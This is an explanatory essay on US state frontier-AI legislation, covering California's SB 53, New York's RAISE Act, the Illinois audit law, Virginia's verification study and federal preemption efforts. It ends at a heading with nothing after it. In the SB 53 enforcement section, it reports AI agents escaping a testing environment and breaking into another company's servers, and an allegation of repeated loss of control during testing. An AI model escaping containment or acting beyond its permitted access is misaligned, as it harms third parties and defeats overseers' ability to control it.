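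Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. He said the law protected communities while letting the AI industry keep growing, and presented California as filling a gap Congress had left. He also said the state might need to adjust the law if a national standard arrived.

Newsom's earlier reasons explain only some of this change. SB 53 uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations that he had criticized, and it does not consider whether a model is used in a hospital or a video game. However, a threshold matters less when crossing it triggers a duty to publish documents rather than liability for disasters. His complaint about "stringent standards" did not apply to SB 53, which lets developers set their own standards.

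### The template

New York and Illinois later built their frontier-model laws on SB 53, so its details matter beyond California. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a company becomes a frontier developer as soon as it starts training a model above the 10^26 threshold. The $500 million threshold for large developers applies to revenue from the previous calendar year, including affiliates' revenue.

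Operations used in later training also count toward the threshold. If a company trains a model with 8 × 10^25 operations and then uses another 3 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning, the total is 1.1 × 10^26 and the law applies. This closes a loophole, since developers now do much of their training after the first run. A startup that lightly adapts another company's frontier model does not appear to become a frontier developer, because it has not itself used that much computing power.

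Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report with each new or substantially modified model. The report lists the model's release date, languages, output types, uses and restrictions, and a way to contact the company. Only large developers must also include the material on risk assessments. A company can put all of this in a system card, a technical document that many developers already publish with new models.

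Only large developers must write a frontier AI framework. It has to cover ten subjects, including:

- the thresholds the company uses to decide that a capability is dangerous, and what it does when a model reaches them;
- how it reviews those safeguards before releasing a model or using it extensively inside the company;
- how it protects unreleased model weights;
- how it manages the risk that a model used internally will get around human oversight.

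The company must review the framework every year. The statute sets no acceptable level of risk for any of the ten subjects, so two companies can set very different thresholds and both comply.

Because of the revenue threshold, a laboratory with billions of dollars of investment but no product could train an extremely powerful model and still have to publish only the basic report. The penalty clause also covers only large developers, so a smaller frontier developer that published nothing would face no fine under SB 53 itself, although the attorney general might try to use the state's general law against unfair business practices.

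SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is at most 0.2 percent of a large developer's annual revenue. Only the attorney general can sue to collect it, and the statute does not authorize courts to order a developer to change its practices. The risk to a developer's reputation is probably a stronger pressure, especially when the company has broken a public promise.

From 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update SB 53's definitions. Legislators must pass another bill to change the threshold, whereas SB 1047 would have let an agency change it by regulation.

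### Compliance in 2026

SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. Anthropic had published a compliance framework in December, covering cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, sabotage by AI and loss of control. It also kept its older voluntary safety policy, which contained much of the same material.

The first public accusation that a company had violated SB 53 came within weeks. In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first of its models that it rated "high" for cybersecurity capability. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had violated the law by not applying the safeguards that its own framework required at that level. OpenAI denied this and said the framework required those safeguards only if the model could also act autonomously for long periods. SB 1047 would have had an auditor examine this dispute over the framework's wording, but SB 53 leaves it to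 the attorney general to decide whether to pursue it.

SB 53 faced a much more serious test in July, when OpenAI's agents escaped a testing environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Pho wrote in September that California officials said the attack did not reach the law's threshold for a mandatory incident report. Wiener responded that Newsom should have signed the original bill.

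Wiener has a point, but SB 1047 had gaps too. Its duties to assess a model before release would not have applied to models that a company was only training or evaluating, though its cybersecurity and shutdown requirements would have applied from the start of training. The bill also defined a safety incident by increased risk, even if no one was hurt, so OpenAI would have had a harder time arguing that it had nothing to report.

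Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation in August and subpoenaed OpenAI in late September, according to the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). His office said it was also monitoring the wider industry's compliance with California law. On November 16 he sued OpenAI in San Francisco, seeking a court order that would change the company's practices and make it give up profits, Boone (2026) reported in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*. OpenAI replied that the suit appeared to single it out for a problem every major laboratory had identified, and that it had published detailed technical and independent reports on the incident.

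California Attorney General Bonta's suit against OpenAI rests on unfair-competition and public-nuisance law, according to the caption of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. Neither claim depends on SB 53, although the complaint alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies and misled the public about its safeguards, and SB 53 penalizes large developers for breaking their published frameworks or misleading people about them. One likely reason is that SB 53 provides only for a fine, whereas the older laws let a judge order changes.

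The complaint also bears on whether SB 53 gets information from developers. Bonta alleges that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with little more than public material, blog posts and redacted messages, and that it has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If he is right, the state learned that number from an investigation rather than from the reports SB 53 requires. SB 1047 would have let the attorney general demand the unredacted safety protocol. SB 53 makes developers keep unredacted copies for five years but gives the state no right to see them on request.

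There is no sign that anyone has paid a penalty under SB 53. After less than a year, that could mean large developers have mostly complied, or that the law demands so little that it is hard to break. The Carnegie report, which supports the law, argues that California still needs stronger ways to evaluate models and to make sure the government learns of serious incidents.

### AB 2013 and the right not to speak

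A transparency law can also fail in court, because the First Amendment protects companies from being forced to speak, and disclosure laws require them to speak. The leading AI case is xAI's challenge to AB 2013.

Newsom signed AB 2013 the day before he vetoed SB 1047. AB 2013 applies to generative AI systems released since 2022 that are available to Californians, and developers had to post their first summaries of training data by January 1, 2026. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that the summaries describe, among other things, where the datasets came from and when the developer collected them.

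xAI sued Bonta in federal court in late 2025, as Simpson, in *xAI v. Bonta*, recounts. The company argued that the law forces it to speak and makes it give away trade secrets, because its choice of training data is part of what makes its models valuable. After the district court refused to suspend the law, xAI appealed. On November 18, 2026, it asked the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, to reverse that refusal. The court had not published a decision ten days later. California's defense is that the law serves "an important governmental interest" in transparency, according to Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*.

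The result of a court challenge will depend heavily on how strictly the judges examine the law. Courts are lenient when a state makes a business disclose plain facts about what it sells. Under *Zauderer*, a 1985 Supreme Court case, such a rule generally survives if the information is factual and uncontroversial, the rule is reasonably related to a legitimate purpose, and it isn't too burdensome. Ingredient labels are the usual example. When a state makes someone express an opinion on a disputed subject, courts may apply strict scrutiny, a test few laws pass, which requires the law to serve a compelling interest by the narrowest means.

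California lost a case on this point in September 2024. A 2022 law, AB 587, required large social media companies to report to the attorney general on how they defined and moderated hate speech, extremism and disinformation. X, which Musk also owns, sued. The Ninth Circuit held that the requirement probably violated the First Amendment because the reports went beyond facts about a product and made a company reveal its opinion on what counts as hate speech or disinformation. In a 2025 settlement, the state agreed not to enforce that part of the law and paid X's legal fees. The ruling did not affect the requirement that X publish its terms of service.

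### How the argument might apply to SB 53

No compelled-speech suit against SB 53 appears to have been filed so far. If one were, the basic transparency report would be the easiest part of the law to defend, because release dates, languages and usage restrictions are much like the information on a product label.

The frontier AI framework and the risk summaries are more vulnerable to legal challenge. They require a developer to explain which capabilities it considers potentially catastrophic, a question on which experts strongly disagree. A company that thinks such fears are exaggerated could argue that the law makes it adopt the state's view of AI before it can sell a model. Submitting the information confidentially might not solve the problem, because in another 2024 case the Ninth Circuit blocked a California requirement that websites assess whether they could expose children to harmful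 content, even though those assessments were not meant for publication.

California would have good answers. Both of the earlier laws put pressure on companies over lawful speech by requiring them to report what posts they removed or what content children could see. SB 53 requires a company to report on tests of its own product. The state's interest in preventing mass death or a billion dollars of damage is also much stronger than its interest in better content moderation. The developer chooses its own thresholds, so it does not have to agree with the state about how likely a catastrophe is. The law also lets companies redact trade secrets, which weakens the other half of xAI's argument.

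The xAI appeal may settle part of this question. If the Ninth Circuit treats a training-data summary as an ordinary commercial disclosure, SB 53 will be easier to defend. If it applies strict scrutiny even to that summary, the framework requirement will be at serious risk of being struck down. A court could do that and leave the rest of SB 53 in place, including the employee protections. But without a compulsory framework, the state would have little to enforce with the penalty for breaking one.

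Developers that already publish safety frameworks have little reason to challenge SB 53 in court, and Anthropic publicly supported the law. xAI is a more likely plaintiff. It sued Colorado over that state's AI Act in April 2026, months after suing California.

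## Audits in New York and Illinois

California's legislators removed the requirement for independent audits from SB 53 shortly before they passed it in September 2025. New York's legislators had already removed it from their frontier-model bill, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. In 2026 Illinois enacted a law on the same template that requires yearly audits, and OpenAI and Anthropic both supported it.

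### The RAISE Act that New York passed

State Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assemblymember Alex Bores, both Democrats, sponsored the RAISE Act, and two Republican senators, George Borrello and Tony Palumbo, joined them. Both chambers passed it by wide margins in June 2025.

The text legislators approved, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), resembled SB 1047. It applied to developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing power to train frontier models. It would have required them to write a safety and security protocol, publish a redacted copy, and keep test records detailed enough for someone else to repeat the tests. It would also have barred them from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion of damage. As in SB 1047, the developer would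 have judged the risk itself.

The bill that passed had no audit requirement. The version Gounardes introduced in March, also in the New York State Senate's records, referred to an audit report and had a section on employees' rights. Legislators dropped both before the vote.

### The rewrite

Opponents then had six months to persuade Governor Kathy Hochul. The AI Alliance, an industry group whose members include Meta and IBM, had called the bill unworkable in June. In November, Leading the Future, a super PAC backed by Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said it would campaign against Bores in his run for Congress, citing his work on the bill. More than 150 parents signed a letter asking Hochul to approve the bill without changes.

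Hochul approved the bill on December 19, 2025, according to BillTrack50 (2025), about a week after Trump's order against state AI laws. New York governors often sign a bill on the understanding that legislators will pass agreed changes, called a chapter amendment, early the next year. Here, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828* repealed the entire text that lawmakers had passed and replaced it. Hochul signed it on March 27, 2026, according to BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 8828*.

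| | Passed in June 2025 | Final law, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10^26 operations and $100 million of compute, plus some smaller models trained on a frontier model's outputs | Over 10^26 operations |
| Companies with the main duties | Over $100 million spent training frontier models | Over $500 million in annual revenue |
| Main duty | Put safeguards in place; no release if the risk is unreasonable | Publish a safety framework and follow it |
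| Size of harm | 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage |
| Outside audit | None | None |
| State's access to safety documents | Nearly unredacted protocol on request | Published version, plus confidential summaries of internal risks |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours, including some incidents that hurt no one | Within 72 hours, with California's narrower definition |
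| Court orders | Attorney general could seek them | Not mentioned |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

Most of the final text comes from SB 53, including the ten subjects that a frontier AI framework must cover. The 2025 bill counted a company's own use of a model as deployment, so the ban on unreasonable risk could have applied to a model that never left the company. The final law defines deployment as making a model available to others, and it does not ban unreasonably risky internal use. A large developer must explain in its framework how it reviews and manages the catastrophic risks of using its models internally, and must follow that framework. It must also send the state a summary of its assessments of these risks, normally every three months.

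New York kept some provisions stricter than California's. Developers have 72 hours to report an incident, while California allows 15 days, and repeat violations can cost $3 million each. Large developers must also tell the state who owns them and pay for a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers. But the law has no whistleblower section, and its maximum fines are a tenth of those in the bill that lawmakers passed.

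The final law takes effect on January 1, 2027. The original, stricter text was due to take effect 90 days after signing, around March 19, 2026, so it may technically have been in force for about a week.

Published descriptions sometimes mix up the versions of New York's law. *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (Dougherty, 2026) reports that New York requires one independent audit when a developer becomes large enough for the law to cover it. Neither version has that requirement, and the law firm comparison in *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026) confirms that neither New York nor California requires audits. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway et al., 2026) attributes to New York a 100-person harm threshold that comes from the repealed text.

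In May 2026 Gounardes tried again to require audits by introducing a separate bill, and Jordan Wright introduced a companion bill in the Assembly (Smith Moses, *Require Outside AI Audits*, 2026). Both were still in committee in July.

### How Illinois passed an audit requirement

When senators introduced Illinois Senate Bill 315 in January 2025, it would have made only technical changes to a law on predatory loans, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) including testing requirement*. Illinois legislators often introduce placeholder bills like this because the state constitution requires each chamber to read a bill on three different days, and a placeholder lets them start the readings early. In 2026 the Senate replaced the entire text with a frontier AI law.

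Senator Mary Edly-Allen and Representative Daniel Didech, both Democrats, sponsored the new version. The Senate passed it on May 21, 2026, after four floor amendments, and the legislature finished its work on May 29, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Organisational requirement in Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB0315)*. The reported votes were 52–5 in the Senate and 110–0 in the House. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on July 6.

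Dougherty reports that all five votes against the bill came from Republican senators. Democrats held 40 of the 59 Senate seats and 78 of the 118 House seats, so at least 12 Republican senators and 32 Republican representatives must have voted for it. That is far more Republican support than SB 53 got in the California Assembly, where only four Republicans voted yes. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* classifies the bill's sponsorship as "Broadly Bipartisan". After the signing, the Illinois Senate GOP described the law in neutral terms on its website, in *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026).

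TechNet, a trade group of technology executives, objected to the audits. Its representative, Ninia Linero, told a committee on May 20 that the bill would make private companies reach "highly subjective determinations" about AI safety without national standards or certification for auditors. The Senate passed the bill the next day.

OpenAI had declined to endorse SB 53 the year before and still preferred a federal law. But Caitlin Niedermeyer of OpenAI told an Illinois Senate committee in April that similar laws in Illinois, California and New York could help create "a de facto national direction of travel". Illinois lawmakers estimate that the three states account for about 40 percent of the American AI market and about 20 percent of the population. Anthropic, which had already endorsed SB 53, sent representatives to the Illinois signing.

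The companies also had unstated reasons to accept SB 315. California already required them to publish frameworks and follow them, so most of the bill cost them almost nothing extra. The audit requirement was new, but it would not start until 2028, and every competitor above the threshold would have to pay for an audit too. Illinois would also accept compliance with a future federal rule in place of its own, but only if the federal rule required audits at least as strict. Legislators voted before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, so that incident cannot explain the result.

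### The Illinois audit, step by step

Section 10 of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* contains both the audit rules and the duties that the auditor checks.

Only large frontier developers, which must meet the same $500 million revenue threshold as in California, have to hire an auditor. They must do so every year, starting on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after they first qualify, whichever is later. If a company's revenue first passes $500 million during 2028, it qualifies on January 1, 2029, and its audit duty starts on April 1 that year.

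The company chooses and pays its auditor. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the company may not tie any payment to the audit's result. The auditor must have experience employing or contracting with people who have technical expertise in frontier model safety. The state doesn't license or approve auditors, and a company may keep the same one indefinitely.

The company must give the auditor all the materials the auditor reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of everything it has published under the act. It can require the auditor to read them on company premises and can restrict copying and note-taking. The act does not expressly give the auditor access to the model itself.

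The audit covers the developer's duties in section 10, which are to have a framework on all ten subjects, follow it, review it every year, publish transparency reports, send the state summaries of internal risks, and not mislead anyone about any of this. The duty to report incidents is in a different section, so the audit does not directly cover it. An auditor might still find an unreported incident, because the framework has to explain how the developer identifies and responds to such incidents.

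In the report, the auditor must say whether the developer has "substantially complied", describe any material deviations and the reasons for them, and recommend improvements. The auditor must also assess the company's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior staff responsible for compliance have real authority. The report lists the people who did the work, any conflicts of interest, and the methods and information they used. The lead auditor signs it.

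Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to both the attorney general and the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security. The developer may redact material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but must explain the redactions as far as it can. State officials can ask for access, but the developer may still make the same redactions. The act exempts unredacted audit reports from public records requests, so legislators apparently expected the state to hold some, but it gives officials no clear way to demand one.

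The Illinois act sets no deadline for finishing an audit. A developer that hires an auditor in January 2028 could receive the report many months later, and the 30-day period starts only then. Illinois residents may have to wait until late 2028 or 2029 to read the first report.

| Date | What begins |
|---|---|
| January 1, 2027 | The act takes effect. Large developers file ownership statements and pay fees, and employee protections apply. Incident and transparency reports seem to start too, since the act gives no later date for them. |
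| January 1, 2028 | Large developers must publish and follow a framework, and hire their first auditors. |
| January 1, 2029 | The state's first yearly report on incidents and suggested changes to the law is due. |

A large developer risks a penalty if it skips its audit, breaks its own framework, fails to publish a required document or makes a misleading statement about catastrophic risk. The maximum is $1 million the first time and $3 million for each repeat. Only the attorney general can sue for these penalties. The emergency management agency can separately charge $1,000 a day for a missing or false ownership statement.

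A bad audit does not by itself lead to a penalty. The attorney general would have to bring a case over the underlying violation, starting from the redacted report. The company could also pay $1 million rather than admit an outside auditor, but it would then have to explain publicly why it had no audit when its competitors did.

### Checking compliance and judging adequacy

Suppose a developer promises in its framework that its staff will ask a model 200 questions about making dangerous pathogens before releasing it. If the model answers more than half correctly, they will add a filter that blocks such questions.

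An auditor checking compliance would use the records to see whether the staff tested the version they released, whether they counted the answers correctly, and whether the filter was on when customers got access.

Someone judging whether the framework is adequate would ask whether those 200 questions cover the steps that make pathogens hard to produce, why the limit is half and not a quarter, and how long a determined user needs to get past the filter. The company could pass its compliance audit even if a user could get past the filter in ten minutes, as long as the framework never promised a strong one.

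Illinois requires the compliance audit. Scott Wisor, policy director of the Secure AI Project, who helped shape the bill, acknowledged to Dougherty at the signing that a company could do everything in its framework, have an evaluator confirm it, and still release something risky. He would like outsiders to judge a model's risks and whether it is ready for release.

The Illinois audit goes a little further than matching promises to records, because the auditor must also assess internal controls. A framework must describe how the developer uses third parties to test whether its safeguards work. If a developer commits to outside testing in its framework, the auditor can check that the testing took place, but the developer decides how much to commit to.

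Audits could encourage companies to write vague frameworks, because a more specific framework can be broken in more ways. A promise to "consider appropriate safeguards," for example, is almost impossible to violate. Companies also have reasons to be specific, since customers and researchers read these documents, but an auditor can do little when a framework contains few firm commitments.

TechNet's complaint about subjective judgments is much stronger against adequacy assessments than against the audit that Illinois adopted. An auditor can check whether a company ran a test it promised even if there is no national standard for how safe a model should be. Disputes about wording will still arise. In the Midas Project's dispute with OpenAI over GPT-5.3-Codex, for example, an Illinois auditor would have had to decide whether OpenAI's framework required the disputed safeguards and explain the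 decision in a report.

The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* compares AI auditors to the accounting firms that check the books of large companies. The coalition is an advocacy group that commented on the Illinois bill's language. The comparison is useful, but an accountant checks a company's books against rules written by an outside body, whereas an AI auditor in Illinois mostly checks a developer against the developer's own rules.

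### Virginia's licensing plan becomes a study

Virginia considered an adequacy assessment in the same year. *Senate Bill No. 384* (2026), by Democratic Senator Angelia Williams Graves, would have let the state license independent verification organizations (IVOs). Delegate Cliff Hayes, also a Democrat, introduced a companion bill, HB 797, in the House.

To get a license, an organization would have had to name the risks it meant to assess and propose, for each one, a definition of acceptable risk, a way to measure it, target numbers, and the safeguards developers would need. The Virginia Information Technologies Agency (VITA), which runs the state government's technology, would have granted a license only if the plan was good enough to bring the risk down to the acceptable level. The organization would then have verified AI models or applications under its plan, kept monitoring them, and withdrawn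 verification from developers who stopped meeting the requirements.

The bill was weaker than the Illinois law in that it did not require any developer to get verified. But a verified product would have had to meet a standard that its maker had not written. Verifiers would have had a strong reason to be careful, because VITA would have had to revoke a verifier's license if a product it verified caused material harm of the kind the verifier was supposed to prevent. VITA could have allowed time to fix the problem first if that served the public interest.

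On February 4, 2026, the Senate Finance and Appropriations Committee replaced the whole bill with an order for a study, according to the substitute text from the Virginia General Assembly. Cost was probably one reason, since the committee handles the budget. Two days later, the Virginia Department of Planning and Budget's *State Fiscal Impact Statement* (2026) estimated that VITA would need $1 million to set up the House's licensing program and $860,000 for the first year, rising to about $1.4 million a year by 2031. The first-year figure included $500,000 to review 20 medium- and high-risk uses of AI at about $25,000 each. The study needed only $25,000 in total, according to a budget amendment, the Virginia General Assembly's *JCOTS* (2026).

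The study version passed the two chambers easily, 84–14 and 40–0, according to Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes verification organizations and welcomed the result as a landmark. Governor Abigail Spanberger approved HB 797 on April 8 (FastDemocracy, *Artificial intelligence; framework for person/entity acting as an independent verification org*, 2026).

The Virginia General Assembly's *Chapter 426* assigns the study to the Joint Commission on Technology and Science, a body of legislators. The commission must consider how dangerous the AI systems used in Virginia are, whether anyone can measure those risks, what other states do, and what a verification program would cost. If it favors a program, it must also consider whether licensing is feasible and whether the Virginia Information Technologies Agency or another agency could manage it. Its report was due on November 1, 2026. The General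 Assembly's list of required reports still showed it as pending in August, and it does not appear to have come out since.

Meanwhile, the state's legislative watchdog gave lawmakers a reason to doubt VITA. *Virginia IT agency is ‘falling short’ in AI oversight, state watchdog warns* (Mirshahi, 2026) reports that the watchdog found the agency had unclear rules on AI and no guidance on assessing risks. Without that guidance, the agency would have struggled to decide whether a private verifier's plan was adequate. Hayes did not seem discouraged, and predicted in *Delegate* (Kutner, 2026) that Virginia would regulate AI in 2027. The Transparency Coalition expects legislators to consider a licensing bill early that year if the study goes as intended.

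Virginia technically enacted an AI law in 2026, by a nearly unanimous vote, but it places no requirements on AI companies. The only reporting it requires is from legislators to other legislators.

### The shortage of auditors

Illinois requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", a phrase from financial accounting. No equivalent standards exist for the safety of frontier models, and few people could do the work. *Going pro* (2025), from the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research group, found that efforts to check AI systems were fragmented and largely ad hoc, and discussed whether turning them into a profession would help. *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), from the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, calls the assessment of AI systems an open technical and policy challenge. Assessors often cannot tell whether their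 tests measure what they are meant to, and experts disagree about which risks matter most.

These are good reasons to be cautious about adequacy assessments. They apply less to compliance audits, which require people who understand how the tests work but not a settled science of what is safe. Accountants already report on whether technology companies' security controls work as described, and many customers demand these reports before buying software. An Illinois audit could use the same method and add a few AI safety specialists.

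Defenders of the law can also reply that an auditing profession won't appear until someone has to hire auditors. Before 2026, AI developers could choose whether to invite outside testers and could end the arrangement at any time. Illinois gives would-be auditors guaranteed customers and 18 months to prepare. The history of financial audits only partly supports this argument. From 1933, federal law required companies that sold shares to the public to get independent audits, and demand for accountants grew enormously. But New York had licensed public accountants since 1896, so Congress was relying on an existing profession.

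New York City's experience is less encouraging. Since 2023 it has required yearly bias audits of automated hiring tools, and auditing firms soon began to offer them. But researchers who checked 391 employers found published audits from only 18. Employers could decide whether their software was covered, and many may have decided that it wasn't. This problem should be smaller in Illinois, where the revenue and compute thresholds leave little doubt about which companies are covered and the attorney general has perhaps a dozen to watch.

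California has separately started to build the auditing profession. Newsom signed two bills on outside assessment in September 2026, CIO Dive reported. SB 813 sets up a voluntary system for verification organizations under the state's Government Operations Agency, according to the California State Senate. AB 1405 creates a public registry of AI auditors with standards for independence, and the Transparency Coalition says it bars unregistered firms from offering or doing AI audits. An earlier version of SB 813 would have created a commission to write "minimum compliance" standards for legal requirements and "advanced safety" standards for systems that do substantially better than the law requires, according to the California State Assembly's analysis.

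The registry could affect audits under the Illinois law because OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all have their headquarters in California. An auditor who visits their offices to read confidential documents may have to register in California first. Illinois would then get some screening of auditors that its own law doesn't provide.

Independence may be the hardest problem. The market has perhaps a dozen clients, so each one is a large share of an auditor's business, and each decides every year whether to hire its auditor again. Illinois bans payments that depend on the result, but a company can still replace an auditor whose report it dislikes. Financial auditing had a similar problem for decades. Arthur Andersen approved Enron's accounts and collapsed after the fraud came out, and in 2002 Congress created a board to inspect the firms that audit public companies. Virginia's original bill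 would have given VITA a similar role, with money to audit the verifiers and the power to revoke their licenses. Illinois has not assigned any agency to inspect its auditors.

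## Federal preemption and Utah's HB 286

Congress can override every state transparency law with a single statute, and in May 2025 the House voted to do roughly that. Its version of the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, a large tax and spending bill that passed 215–214, would have barred states and cities for ten years from enforcing laws that regulated AI models, AI systems or automated decisions. It would have exempted laws that made AI easier to deploy and general laws that treated AI like any other technology. Neither exemption would have covered a law like SB 53, which singles out frontier models.

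### The ten-year moratorium

Republican leaders used a budget bill because the Senate can pass one by a simple majority, while most other bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster. But Senate rules require every provision of a budget bill to be mainly about federal money, and a ban on state laws is not. Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, who chairs the Commerce Committee, therefore turned the ban into a condition on grants. States that wanted part of $500 million in new broadband money would have had to stop enforcing their AI laws.

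Cruz and much of the technology industry argued that fifty sets of rules would slow American companies in their race with China. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, opposed the ban as too blunt and proposed a federal transparency requirement instead.

Many Republicans in the states objected too. Governor Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, once Trump's press secretary, and 16 other Republican governors asked congressional leaders to remove the clause. Several had signed AI laws on matters such as deepfakes, and they saw the ban as an attack on the states' power to protect residents. In Utah, dozens of legislators from both parties, including House Speaker Mike Schultz, signed a letter against it, according to FOX 13's *Utah lawmakers break with Trump, oppose AI moratorium in Big Beautiful Bill*. KSL NewsRadio (2025) interviewed another signer, Representative Doug Fiefia.

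Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee wanted to defend her state's 2024 ELVIS Act, which protects musicians from AI copies of their voices. She negotiated a compromise with Cruz for a five-year pause, with exemptions for child safety and for laws like Tennessee's. She abandoned it a day later, saying it could still let technology companies exploit children and artists.

On July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99–1 for Blackburn's amendment to remove the clause. Only Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, voted to keep it. The count overstates opposition to preemption because Cruz voted to remove the clause after the compromise collapsed, and other senators who voted with him still wanted Congress to override state laws in a different form.

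### From the defense bill to an executive order

House leaders tried again in November 2025 with the annual defense bill, and Trump publicly asked Congress for one federal standard. The bill needed Democratic votes in the Senate, and some Republican governors, including Ron DeSantis of Florida, objected again. In early December the House majority leader, Steve Scalise, conceded that the bill would not include preemption.

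On December 11, 2025, Trump signed an executive order calling for a single national standard for AI (Federal Register, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). He argued that fifty different regimes make compliance harder, particularly for start-ups. He also argued that some states make companies build ideological bias into their models, citing Colorado's ban on "algorithmic discrimination", and that some state laws regulate conduct outside the state's borders.

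The first reason matters most for transparency laws, and it is partly valid. A developer that must report the same incident to New York and California by different deadlines needs two procedures, and the second report may give the public no new information. But the frontier-model laws are similar enough that a company can reuse most of its documents. The point about start-ups is weaker because the main duties in those laws apply only to very large companies.

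Because the order did not itself preempt state laws, as VanDruff and Gorecki (2025), in *New Executive Order Targets State AI Laws*, pointed out, Trump gave several agencies work to do:

- The attorney general had 30 days to set up an AI Litigation Task Force, whose only job would be to challenge state AI laws in court.
- The Commerce Department had 90 days to publish a list of "onerous" state laws. It had to include any that might force developers to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment.
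- Commerce also had 90 days to make states on the list ineligible for some federal broadband money, as far as the law allowed.
- The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, had 90 days to explain when federal law overrides state laws that make AI models alter truthful answers.
- The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) had to consider a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws.

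### What the agencies have produced

The attorney general created the task force in January 2026. The Justice Department's first known move against a state AI law came on April 24, when it joined xAI's lawsuit against Colorado. According to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*, the department's statement did not mention the task force, but the move could well have come from Trump's order. In August the department also backed xAI's existing lawsuit against Minnesota's ban on AI tools that make fake nude images, Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026) reported.

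There is no sign of a federal suit against the frontier-model laws in California, New York or Illinois, and such a suit would be hard to win. The order suggests arguing that state laws burden interstate commerce. The Supreme Court weakened that argument for laws that treat local and outside companies alike in 2023, when it upheld a California law on how farmers raise pigs even though most of the pork came from other states. The order also suggests arguing that federal regulations already override the state laws, but there are no federal regulations of frontier models. The First Amendment argument, which xAI is already making against AB 2013, is more promising for the government.

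The Commerce Department missed its March 11, 2026 deadline. It had published neither the list nor the broadband conditions by late April, according to Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026), and it does not appear to have published the list since. The FCC's deadline is counted from the list's publication, so the order does not yet require the FCC to start work on a federal disclosure standard.

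The broadband threat also depends on the list. It applies to money that states have left from the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment program, a $42 billion fund that Congress created in 2021, after paying to build networks. About $20 billion was still on hold at the end of June, according to Roll Call's *Billions in rural broadband funds still on hold* (2026). Arielle Roth, the official in charge, told a House subcommittee that new guidance would come "this summer".

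A clearer use of broadband money against state law came in October, though it concerned internet regulation rather than AI. Dayen (2026) reported in *Trump Administration Could Nullify California Internet Protections* that if Governor Newsom accepted a $1.42 billion grant, California could not enforce its internet regulations for 14 years. If states accept such terms, the administration could try the same with AI laws.

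The FTC released a draft on July 1, almost four months late. The draft (FTC, 2026) argues that a company deceives consumers if it distorts a model's answers for undisclosed ideological purposes, and that a state law like Colorado's is "impliedly preempted" where it conflicts with federal rules. Comments closed on July 31, and the commission does not appear to have issued a final version. The argument does not apply to laws like SB 53, because publishing a safety framework does not change what a model tells its users.

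### What HB 286 would have required

The administration had more success with Republican legislators than with its formal instruments. The best-documented case is Utah's HB 286, which Fiefia, a Republican from Herriman, published on January 19, 2026, the day before the legislative session began. The bill's Senate sponsor, Michael McKell, is also a Republican.

The Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (2026), in the version that reached the House floor, took most of its structure from California's SB 53. It used the same compute and revenue thresholds and would have given large developers much the same duties, including publishing a "public safety plan" on the ten subjects of that law's framework and submitting quarterly summaries of internal risks. Its maximum penalties matched those in New York's final law, and it did not require audits.

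Fiefia added a second plan, on child safety. Large frontier developers whose chatbots had at least a million monthly users and were likely to attract minors would have had to publish how they assessed and reduced the risk that a chatbot would seriously harm a child, and report cases in which it did so. A chatbot's conduct would have counted if a person who behaved the same way would have intentionally or recklessly caused a minor's death, injury or severe emotional distress. Companies would have found this test hard to apply, since one user's distress may have many causes and the company sees only the conversation.

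The bill's definition of a critical safety incident was broader than California's. It would have covered any unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, even if no one was hurt, and a loss of control that showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Developers would have had to report incidents to Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy by the same deadlines as in California.

The bill would also have protected any employee of a frontier developer who reported a serious danger or a violation to the state in the required way. An employee who suffered retaliation could have sued for reinstatement and double back pay.

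### How the bill died

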